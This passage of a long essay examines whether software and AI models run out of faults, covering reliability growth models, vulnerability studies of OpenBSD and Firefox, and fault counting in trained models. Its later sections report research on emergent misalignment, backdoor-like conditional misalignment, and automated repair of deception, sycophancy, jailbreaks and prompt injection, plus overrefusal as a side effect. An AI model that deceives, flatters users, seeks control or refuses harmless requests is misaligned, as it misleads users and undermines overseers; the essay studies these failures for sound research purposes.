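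Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the original limit still applies in the long run, because t − s eventually becomes almost equal to t. The argument holds if each faulty repair replaces one fault with another and such repairs eventually stop. They extend it to faults added by upgrades, but it fails if upgrades keep adding faults at a steady rate.

### Demonstrating one failure in a billion

Critical aircraft systems may have a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Miller explains the figure with a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying at most ten hours a day for 30 years. The fleet accumulates about 100 million hours, so at that rate it has a 90 percent chance of never having such a failure.

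Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a program's probability of failure is below one in a billion. If a program fails each randomly chosen test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) for small p. To be 99 percent confident that p is below one in a billion, we need enough tests that a program with p equal to one in a billion would have only a 1 percent chance of passing them all. This requires np = 4.6, or 4.6 billion tests without a failure. If each test represents an hour of operation, the tests would take about 525,000 years.

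The program also has to be much more reliable than the target requires to have a good chance of passing. For a 90 percent chance, its failure probability must be about one in 44 billion.

Growth models also use the earlier failures, but they don't save enough time. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) extended the geometric series of failure rates that Nagel and Skrivan had measured in six programs. In one program, testers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and finding the last of them would take about 22 billion tests. Even if the program received only one input a minute in operation and testing ran 1,000 times faster, finding that fault would take 42 years. For the other five programs, the figure was between 19 and 66 years. These calculations assume that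 the series continues unchanged far beyond the measured rates.

The failure-free calculation doesn't depend on any distribution of per-fault rates, but it requires test inputs that match actual use. Miller doubts that anyone could know that use precisely enough at this level. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to adjust the confidence limit when tests and use differ, but the analyst still needs to know how they differ. To avoid assuming that repairs are perfect, Miller suggests treating each repaired version as a new program, which restarts the count of failure-free tests.

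Other evidence can shorten the test only if it is already very strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that an analyst who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and sees no failures in a given period, should expect an even chance of seeing none in the next period of the same length. Miller considers an analyst who is 99 percent sure that a program is perfect and otherwise expects one failure in a million tests. About 2.3 million failure-free tests would then bring the average failure probability down to one in a billion. This is one two-thousandth of 4.6 billion, but the reduction comes entirely from the analyst's initial confidence and the assumption that any fault would cause a failure at least once in a million tests on average.

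The aviation standard DO-178A, issued in 1985, set no numerical limit on the probability of software errors remaining after verification. Its drafting committee had examined the available estimation methods and concluded that none gave results it could trust at the required level.

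## Do security vulnerabilities run out?

Thousands of people have spent decades searching widely used programs for security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a fault that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner forbids, such as reveal private data. Public databases record when people reported each vulnerability, so researchers can use decades of data to test the assumption that a program has a fixed number of faults and that people can find them all.

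### How searching differs from testing

A vulnerability discovery model applies the mathematics of reliability growth to vulnerability reports. It counts discoveries instead of failures in use, which changes the meaning of the per-fault rate, φ. As Rescorla notes in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), people seldom trigger a vulnerability by accident, so researchers usually have to inspect the program to find it. φ therefore depends on the researchers' skill and tools instead of the operational profile, and it can change suddenly when a better tool appears.

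The databases also give calendar dates, not hours of searching. If W(t) is the total search effort by date t, the logarithmic model becomes

μ(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θW(t))

With θ = 0.0135, each doubling of W eventually adds about 51 discoveries. If the total effort doubles every year, searchers keep finding about 51 vulnerabilities a year, although each takes more work than the last. The reports stop if searchers lose interest, regardless of how many vulnerabilities remain.

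A serious vulnerability called Heartbleed became public in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, monthly changes to the code had tripled, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. It concludes that a low count of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody is looking hard. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of people submitting repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. The extra people may have found more vulnerabilities, or they may have been needed because there were more to fix.

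### Rescorla's four programs

Rescorla asked whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities makes software safer. If a program has few vulnerabilities, each fix leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. If the supply is practically unlimited, attackers would probably never have found the one that was published, and publishing it mainly helps them break into computers whose owners haven't installed the fix.

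He used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. To stop new code from replacing the vulnerabilities that people had removed, he followed individual releases of each program. For four releases, he fitted a straight line to the number of reports in each quarter:

| Release | Date | Vulnerabilities | Change in quarterly reports, per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
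| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this steep, in either direction, if the true rate were constant. None of the p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Goel and Okumoto's curve showed no significant decline either, and could not be fitted to the Windows data. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

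Rescorla pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities that he could date and got a falling curve with a half-life of 34 months and an implied total of 1,521. He did not trust this result because data that end in 2003 can't contain a five-year-old vulnerability in a program released in 2001, so old vulnerabilities would look rare even if searchers found them at a constant rate. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate.

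This is weaker than evidence that the rate was constant. The line for Red Hat falls from about eight reports a quarter to between one and two, but with only 51 reports, even that decline is not statistically significant. Windows NT 4.0 is the best evidence against depletion, because it has more than a hundred reports over almost seven years and its line rises slightly.

### The oldest vulnerabilities in OpenBSD

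In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They reasoned that if vulnerability reports did not decline for OpenBSD, they presumably would not decline for less carefully maintained systems.

They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and searched old versions of the source code to find when each first appeared. They called 87 of these "foundational" because they were already in version 2.3, the first release in the study. At least 61 percent of the code in the last version studied had not changed since version 2.3.

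Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. If the reporting rate had been constant, a split this uneven would occur in about two of every thousand studies. But the decline was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the foundational vulnerabilities.

Ozment and Schechter then tried seven reliability growth models. Only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data acceptably and predicted the next report well enough. According to this model, the rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42.

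They also give the model's estimate that people had found 67.6 percent of the foundational vulnerabilities, which implies a total of about 129. But the logarithmic model sets no upper limit on the number of vulnerabilities, so the curve they fitted would pass 129 about six years after the study and keep rising. Their data therefore support the conclusion that reports declined, but not an estimate of how many vulnerabilities remained.

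In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They concluded that both programs had become less vulnerable over time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both used the Laplace test, which checks whether events come earlier on average than they would at a constant rate. The test also indicated a significant decline at the very end of each record for Rescorla's four programs, but he considered this unreliable because the data were incomplete. In OpenBSD, the decline became significant only by the end of the sixth year, while Rescorla had only about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat.

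The studies also dated vulnerabilities differently. Rescorla relied on the oldest affected version listed in ICAT. Ozment and Schechter object that ICAT can leave out old versions, which makes vulnerabilities look newer than they are. This was a good reason to collect better data, but it doesn't easily explain why Rescorla found so little depletion because, as he points out, such omissions should make depletion look faster than it is.

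Parts of Ozment and Schechter's method could also exaggerate depletion. They often could not separate vulnerabilities that an outside supplier had fixed in a single patch, so they counted them as one. They acknowledge that having fewer data points may make vulnerabilities appear to run out sooner. They also could not measure search effort, so part of the decline may have occurred because people lost interest in old code.

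Replying to Rescorla on the Bugtraq security mailing list, Whelan (2004) raised the problem of new vulnerabilities by comparing repairs to bailing out a leaking ship, where the water level may not fall even though bailing helps. This is a good objection to judging progress by the total number of reports, but a weaker one to Rescorla's analysis, because he followed particular releases.

### The rising cost of fuzzing

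Fuzzing avoids some of these problems because it makes search effort measurable. A fuzzer is a program that generates many inputs and checks whether any of them crash another program. Google had been fuzzing its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and had found about 16,000 faults in its Chrome browser this way.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how many more machines it takes to find one more vulnerability in the same time. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They estimated the effect of adding machines from these runs by rescaling the discovery times, assuming that twice as many machines would do the same work in half the time. That assumption is optimistic, because real machines lose time sharing their results.

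In one set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, every doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries. A linear fit of the number of extra discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Finding the same vulnerabilities faster took far fewer extra machines, since doubling the number of machines halved the time.

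Böhme and Falk explain both results with a formula for the expected number of discoveries after n random inputs:

S(n) = Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that one input reveals vulnerability i. For small pᵢ, this is Miller's sum over faults with unequal rates, with inputs in place of hours. Probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale therefore give a logarithmic curve again. Böhme and Falk confirmed this by simulation and noted that the rule fails if all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find.

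Their "exponential cost" is the logarithmic model read in the other direction. Solving its formula for time gives

t = (e^(θμ) − 1)/(λ₀θ)

so late in a search, each further discovery multiplies the total effort by e^θ. With θ = 0.0135, that is only 1.4 percent more effort per discovery. In a hypothetical case that Böhme and Falk describe, Google finds five more critical faults by using 100 times as many machines. Each of those discoveries multiplies the cost by about 2.5. Exponential cost can therefore be mild or prohibitive, depending on θ.

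The pattern can't continue indefinitely in a test with 25 known vulnerabilities, and it can break before they run out. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed the program LibXML2 for three months, the number of useful inputs rose along a straight line on the logarithmic scale, then increased suddenly and followed a second line. This number measured progress through the code, not vulnerabilities, but it shows that a trend can change even when the search tool stays the same.

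Practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk argued that improving the fuzzer is better than buying more machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, said that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the cost by orders of magnitude.

### AI systems search Firefox

In 2026, Mozilla, which develops Firefox, used AI models to search code that people and fuzzers had already examined for years. It announced the results in April in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). A zero-day is a vulnerability that the developers don't yet know about. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes the main figures:

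- A search with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the company Anthropic, led to repairs for 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148.
- The first search with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led to repairs for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.

daily.dev's summary of *Behind the scenes hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the severity of the 271 as 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security faults in its April releases altogether. The vulnerabilities that survive a long search are therefore not necessarily minor. Rescorla had found something similar, since the half-life in his pooled data was slightly longer for severe vulnerabilities than for all of them.

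According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every vulnerability it had seen in these results. This suggests that experts had missed the vulnerabilities for lack of time.

Other old code besides Firefox has also yielded more vulnerabilities. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. One in OpenBSD was 27 years old, so it must have entered the code around 1999, early in the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and survived for two decades after their study ended.

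### How a stronger searcher reopens the curve

The increase from 22 to 271 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the earlier search had nearly exhausted Firefox's vulnerabilities. It doesn't measure how much better the newer model is, because Mozilla had also been building a system that ran many searches in parallel, and more searching and better preparation may explain part of the increase.

The 160-fault program with rates spread over eight tenfold bands shows how fault discovery can speed up again after slowing. After 1,000 hours, searchers have found 65 faults and are finding a new one about every 115 hours. If a new tool then made every remaining fault 1,000 times as easy to find, they would find about six faults in the first hour of using it and 60 in the first 1,000 hours. By then, discoveries would again have slowed to one every 115 hours, with 35 faults still in the program.

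The same tool would find practically nothing in a program that had started with 100 faults, each with a discovery rate of 0.01 an hour, because after 1,000 hours of searching that program would almost certainly have none left. A jump in discoveries after a change of tool is therefore evidence that the earlier slowdown wasn't caused by a shortage of remaining vulnerabilities. When analysts fit a finite model to one searcher's record, the total they estimate is best read as the number of vulnerabilities that searcher could find, not the number in the program.

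A new tool may change the order in which searchers find faults as well as speed up the search. Some faults may have a rate of practically zero for a fuzzer, because its random inputs never reach the relevant code, but a high rate for an AI model that reads the code. Rescorla raised the related possibility that researchers discover a new class of vulnerability, quickly find the easy examples and then move on.

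Testing whether repeated searches yield less would require searching the same version again with the same model and the same effort, after repairing what the first search found. One search with each of two models isn't enough. Even a steep drop would be hard to interpret, because a second search can find less than a tenth as many faults as the first whether many faults remain or almost none. In the 160-fault program, a second 1,000-hour search with the original tool would find only six faults, compared with 65 in the first, but 89 would remain. In a program with 100 equal faults, two 300-hour searches would find 95 and then about five, leaving practically none.

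### Can defenders find them all?

Mozilla claims in *The zero-days are numbered* that the vulnerabilities in its software are finite and that "we can finally find them all". As part of the reasoning, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says in a passage reproduced by Nick R.J. that Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos Preview could not. He argues that making every discovery cheap would remove the advantage attackers have from being able to spend months looking for a single vulnerability.

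Any given version of Firefox has a finite number of vulnerabilities, but the rarest may still be too hard to find. An AI model can find examples of every category known to people and still miss individual vulnerabilities. But Holley's argument about attackers doesn't require finding every vulnerability. If the remaining ones are very expensive to find even with the best available tools, few attackers will find them.

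False reports make it hard to judge progress by counting. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla recalls that only months earlier, maintainers mostly knew AI-generated vulnerability reports as "unwanted slop". The reports took almost no effort to produce but a long time to check. A searcher who produces two convincing false reports a week will keep doing so after the last real vulnerability is gone, and the unchecked total will rise in a straight line as if the supply of vulnerabilities were endless. According to Mozilla's explanation, quoted by skybrian in *Behind the scenes hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos preview*, newer systems create and run tests to reproduce suspected vulnerabilities and dismiss those they can't reproduce. The Firefox figures are also more reliable than a count of raw reports because they count repairs.

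New code is a more lasting obstacle because it can keep adding vulnerabilities. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities entered the code after Ozment and Schechter's study began, and repairs can add faults too. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as developers make it. Such scanning could greatly reduce the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities even if reports never stop. For example, if developers add one vulnerability every 20 hours on average, and each is discovered at a rate of 0.01 an hour, the program settles at about five undiscovered vulnerabilities. Finding each one ten times as quickly would reduce the average to one half, but there would still be a new report every 20 hours on average.

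## What counts as a fault in a trained model

A finite-failure model assumes that a program starts with N faults. N is fairly easy to define for ordinary software, where a fault is in effect the set of failing inputs that one code change corrects. In the payroll program, for example, one added check corrects every record with no days worked. Such a change is rarely possible in a trained model. The model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples. Each weight affects many outputs, so developers can seldom trace a failure to a few weights. One therefore has to decide what N counts in a trained model before asking whether it is finite.

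### Faults in ordinary programs

The number of faults can be ambiguous even for programs. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) points out that writers on software testing constantly use the word "fault" but almost never define it. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) defines a fault as a part of a program that can be replaced to make the program correct on more inputs, while keeping it correct on all the inputs it already handled correctly.

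Their example is a program that should add up items 1 to n of a list but adds items 0 to n − 1. A programmer can shift the start and end of the loop by one, or make each pass read the next item instead. Either change makes the program correct, but making both makes it incorrect again. By the definition, the program has two faults, although it needs only one repair. In reliability growth models with perfect repair, N is the number of repairs, so here N is one.

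Programmers can live with such ambiguities because a successful repair shows which failures belonged together. Retraining a model gives no such clear answer.

### Inputs, groups and causes

The simplest way to count faults in a trained model is to treat every failing input as a separate fault. But an image classifier may misread many pictures for the same reason, so researchers often group similar failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes each misclassified image by a list of features, finds dense clusters of similar images, and counts each cluster as one fault. Each of six combinations of classifier and image collection produced between 2,880 and 11,296 misclassified images, which formed between 85 and 187 clusters. The classifier with the fewest misclassified images had the most clusters.

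These totals depend on settings such as the minimum cluster size, so 187 is not a property of the classifier. The researchers tried several settings and kept those that produced the best clusters, which is reasonable for their purpose of comparing test methods. The method also set aside 3 to 9 percent of the misclassified test images because they resembled too few others. Some of those images may be the only visible sign of rare faults, and rare faults determine whether a total is finite. *CAFD* (2026), for example, still uses the approach.

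One can also count causes in training. *TopoMap* (2025) cites a definition by Humbatova and colleagues, in which a fault is a shortcoming that results from a human mistake in developing or training the model. Mislabelling thousands of images would then be one fault. Under this definition, some failures involve no fault, since a model can misread a blurred photograph even if nobody made a mistake. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) similarly argues that a misclassification doesn't necessarily imply a fault, because no model can guarantee complete accuracy.

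An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer employees' payroll questions, and testers record eight failures in this order:

1. It agrees with an employee's false claim that overtime is tax-free.
2. It invents a rule of the pension scheme.
3. It agrees that 15 percent of 2,400 is 300.
4. It invents a deadline for claiming expenses.
5. It agrees that interns get no holiday pay, although they do.
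6. It invents a telephone number for the tax office.
7. It agrees, this time in Spanish, that overtime is tax-free.
8. It invents a court ruling on sick pay.

Suppose also that all eight have one cause: the people who rated answers during training preferred confident, agreeable ones. The last column of the table shows the result of fitting Jelinski and Moranda's model to the discoveries, with time measured in failures.

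| What counts as one fault | Found after four failures | Found after eight failures | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each failing input | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| Each subject | 4 | 7 | about 14 |
| Each type of behaviour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each cause in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Depending on how they are grouped, the same eight failures suggest that the supply of faults is endless, that half the faults have been found, or that all of them have been found.

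Fine grouping can have this effect on real data too. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups pieces of text, rather than failures, by how many words they share. When two pieces had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary to count as the same kind, nearly every piece was its own kind, and the total number of kinds appeared unbounded.

If failures are grouped more broadly, a short list of groups may cover most of them. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) claims that a few recurring patterns account for most failures of language models. It also assumes that, within one area of use, the number of named patterns grows only logarithmically with the number of failures observed. It notes that researchers have yet to test this assumption by counting the patterns in samples of different sizes.

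*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) lets developers choose their own rule for deciding whether a failure is new. A developer can check whether it belongs to a category not yet seen, whether it differs enough from earlier failures, or whether the existing fixes would have prevented it. The last rule is closest to the definition of a fault in software. But whether a failure counts as new under that rule can change if the fixes change, and fixing a trained model often means retraining it.

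### A finite number of possible inputs

N seems to be finite because a language model has a finite number of possible inputs of a given length. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible inputs. The failing inputs are among these, so their number is finite, and so is the number of groups they could be sorted into.

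The argument is correct but of no practical use. If a billion computers had each run a billion tests a second since the universe began, they would have tried about 4 × 10^35 inputs, a negligible share of the 10^5,000 possible. Most of those inputs are gibberish that no user would type, but leaving them out still leaves far too many to test. Even if a writer had only two sensible choices for each of the 1,000 tokens, there would be 2^1,000 inputs, or about 10^301.

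The same argument applies to any program that reads text. The payroll program also has an enormous number of possible input files, but one added check corrects its behavior on a vast number of them at once. The shape of the failure curve therefore depends on how many inputs each repair corrects.

Suppose a model fails on one request in 1,000, and its failures are spread evenly over 10^290 inputs. If each retraining corrected only the input that testers had reported, a million repairs would lower the failure rate by one part in 10^284, so failures would continue at a practically constant rate. Maximum likelihood gives an infinite estimate of N for that pattern, although N is finite here.

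Li, Hays and colleagues prove a more general result for a system that doesn't change during testing. If its possible outputs can be listed one by one, even in an endless list, the probability that the next output shows a new kind of failure never rises and approaches zero. This can happen even with infinitely many kinds of failure, just as the intensity in the logarithmic model approaches zero while μ(t) grows without limit. A developer can't work out from this result how long to test. The failures might be spread over an enormous number of rare kinds, so nobody can put a useful upper limit on the probability at any stage without looking at the test data.

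### Repair by retraining

Developers usually repair a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, or by training a new version. Either method can also change the outputs for inputs that the model already handled correctly.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied this side effect in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). A negative flip is an input that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips can occur even when the new model is more accurate overall. They reduced the number of flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had classified correctly.

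Negative flips also occur in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer releases from four model families. On the HumanEval programming problems, each older release solved between 43 and 125 problems, and its successor failed on 10 to 17 of those. Every update therefore lost at least 8 percent of the problems its predecessor had solved. On a general-knowledge test, an older Qwen model correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

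These were general updates, so the figures don't show how many faults a repair adds. But if each input the model gets wrong counts as one fault, an update that raises accuracy on a set of questions must have corrected more answers than it spoiled, which keeps it below the threshold of one new fault per repair on those questions. Sheng and Lu also found that no single measure, such as the model's confidence in its answer, was the best predictor of flips for every task and update, so developers have to retest widely to find the spoiled answers.

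A targeted repair can have a more specific side effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, can make a model worse at correcting its own wrong answers when a user supplies evidence. In the payroll example, repairing the overtime failure might make the model keep using the wrong tax rate even after an employee has pasted in the official one.

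*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a test of how far such damage spreads. The researchers changed particular facts in a model and retested other facts up to five links away. They also retested 50 unrelated questions to distinguish this spread from a general decline in the model.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues reported a more extreme side effect in 2025, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore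 seems to depend on the intent that the examples imply, and not just on the code.

The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes, but its form depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across test questions.

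The experiments show that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They don't show how often an ordinary repair would go this wrong, because the models were trained on deliberately bad examples, not repaired. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) also cites an objection by Minder and colleagues that narrow data are an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless data.

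More training can appear to undo the damage. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard test questions, but substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding data. The second round of fine-tuning had reduced the failure rate to almost zero under one operational profile but left it much higher under another.

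### When one change removes many failures

Emergent misalignment also suggests that when one round of training causes failures on many subjects, those failures may share a cause that one repair can remove. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effects of four unrelated kinds of training data to one small set of patterns in the model's internal activity. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model without fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4 percent. If this explanation is right, failures on hundreds of different questions could count as one fault, but researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

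*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives more direct evidence that a repair can work broadly. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (cleverly worded prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests). AI agents proposed training methods for small open models and tested each method with about half an hour of training on a single processor. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) at once.

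The agents succeeded on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported that a similar agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues tested in several ways whether the repairs generalised. Scores improved for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The repaired models also did better in almost every comparison when another AI model wrote new conversations to provoke the failure. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are strong evidence that retraining corrects more than the inputs that testers report.

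But the repairs may have generalised only because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. One team worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it processes. Its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 2 percent on another, and worsened the score on a third. Three teams that each used a single jailbreak benchmark also made gains that hardly carried over to others.

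A name such as "prompt injection" may therefore cover several faults that need different repairs. For deception, Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that follows an instruction to lie. The two have different mechanisms, and a repair for one may not work for the other. They chose the unseen benchmarks to test the same mechanism in a new setting, so success on them doesn't show that a repair removes every form of deception.

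They also checked for side effects and rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. The best methods still lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points because the tests were small. A revised version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

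A repair for one failure could make another worse. To test this, agents spent a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. All ten improved in 116 of 340 attempts on one model and in 141 of 227 on the other. Attempts often made one kind of behaviour slightly worse, but rarely significantly worse.

The main drawback was that models refused more harmless requests. On the smaller of the two models, this was one reason for 69 of the 73 rejected repair attempts. The best rejected attempt on that model scored 48.0 for safety, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one. A model that refused every request would have none of the ten failures, but refusing a harmless request is also a failure. So whether a repair reduces the number of faults can depend on whether the list of failures includes such refusals.

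The study provides little evidence about rare faults. Chen and colleagues chose models with plenty of room to improve on each failure, and they acknowledge that their agents can't work on failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their results show that retraining can remove common faults, which testers would find early under either family of reliability models. The number of rare faults that remain is unknown.

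### Which assumptions carry over

Both families of models can describe a search for failures in a trained model whose weights stay fixed. Before the search, the analyst chooses how to group failures, then counts only the first failure in each group. Nothing has to be repaired during the search. If failures in each group occur at a constant rate, Miller's formula for faults with unequal rates gives the expected number of groups found by time t.

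This formula holds even if the groups are dependent, because expected values still add. Dependence does affect how far the actual count may differ from the expected one. If a few shared causes produce most of the failures, the count could vary much more than a Poisson model predicts.

The set of faults does not change as long as the weights and the grouping stay the same. Repeatable usage is a stronger assumption, because people may give a model harder tasks as it improves, or copy a prompt that someone else has used to get round its restrictions. The analyst can reduce this problem by testing on a fixed sample of real requests, but the results then apply only to that kind of use.

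Failures are harder to forecast after a retraining. Jelinski and Moranda's model subtracts the rate of the repaired fault from the total, which requires that the repair leave other faults unchanged. The logarithmic model does not require defining N, but it still assumes the failure rate falls steadily as repairs accumulate. A single retraining could remove most failures of one kind, add some of another and change the rates of the rest, so neither model gives a reliable forecast from the old version's record alone.

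Miller's suggestion to treat each repaired program as a new one therefore suits retrained models well, but it requires a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that a version fails on fewer than one request in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 random requests without a failure, and they must restart the count after each retraining. They can reuse the same requests only if developers have not used them, or the results on them, to improve the model.

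## What failure records of trained models show

Companies rarely publish failure records for their AI systems. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every disengagement and the miles each car has driven. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode because the system signals a problem or the test driver thinks it is unsafe to continue.

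### Self-driving cars in California

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, fitted growth curves to the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They used a nonhomogeneous Poisson process in which a car's failure intensity on day t is

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × x(t)

Here x(t) is the car's mileage that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements per thousand miles at that date. For λ₀(t) they tried Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic formula, which has no limit, and the Gompertz and Weibull formulas, which do. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve that bends to follow the data. The last four columns give each curve's AIC relative to the best of the three formulas, so lower is better:

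| Company | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Musa–Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710 | 224 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −13.5 |
| Cruise | 1,279 | 154 | 0.12 | 3.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
| Pony AI | 191 | 43 | 0.23 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 0 | −19.0 |
| Zoox | 98 | 58 | 0.59 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic formula ranked first only for Zoox, whose disengagement rate showed no sign of falling. The estimate of θ for Zoox was zero, which turns the logarithmic curve into a straight line. All three formulas fitted Zoox's record about equally well, and the logarithmic one ranked first because it has two constants instead of three.

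The Gompertz curve, which puts a limit on total disengagements, and the logarithmic curve, which does not, fit Waymo's record almost equally well. The fitted Gompertz curve implies that a car driving 1,000 miles a day would have had about 60 disengagements by the end of the two years and about 86 if it drove forever. Only Cruise's record favours a limit, by about seven to one over the logarithmic curve.

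Even that limit doesn't mean the software was running out of faults. Time here is the calendar date rather than execution time, so the rate per mile falls with each month, regardless of how far the cars drive. The record also includes every disengagement, so one unrepaired fault can appear many times.

The spline fit the Waymo and Pony AI records much better than any formula did. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) calls the formulas' fit to Waymo's record "not bad" but notes that they can't follow its bends. Pony AI's rate fell steeply, from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.1, but this improvement depends heavily on the first 200 days. In that period, all its disengagements came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day.

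### What else changed during the tests

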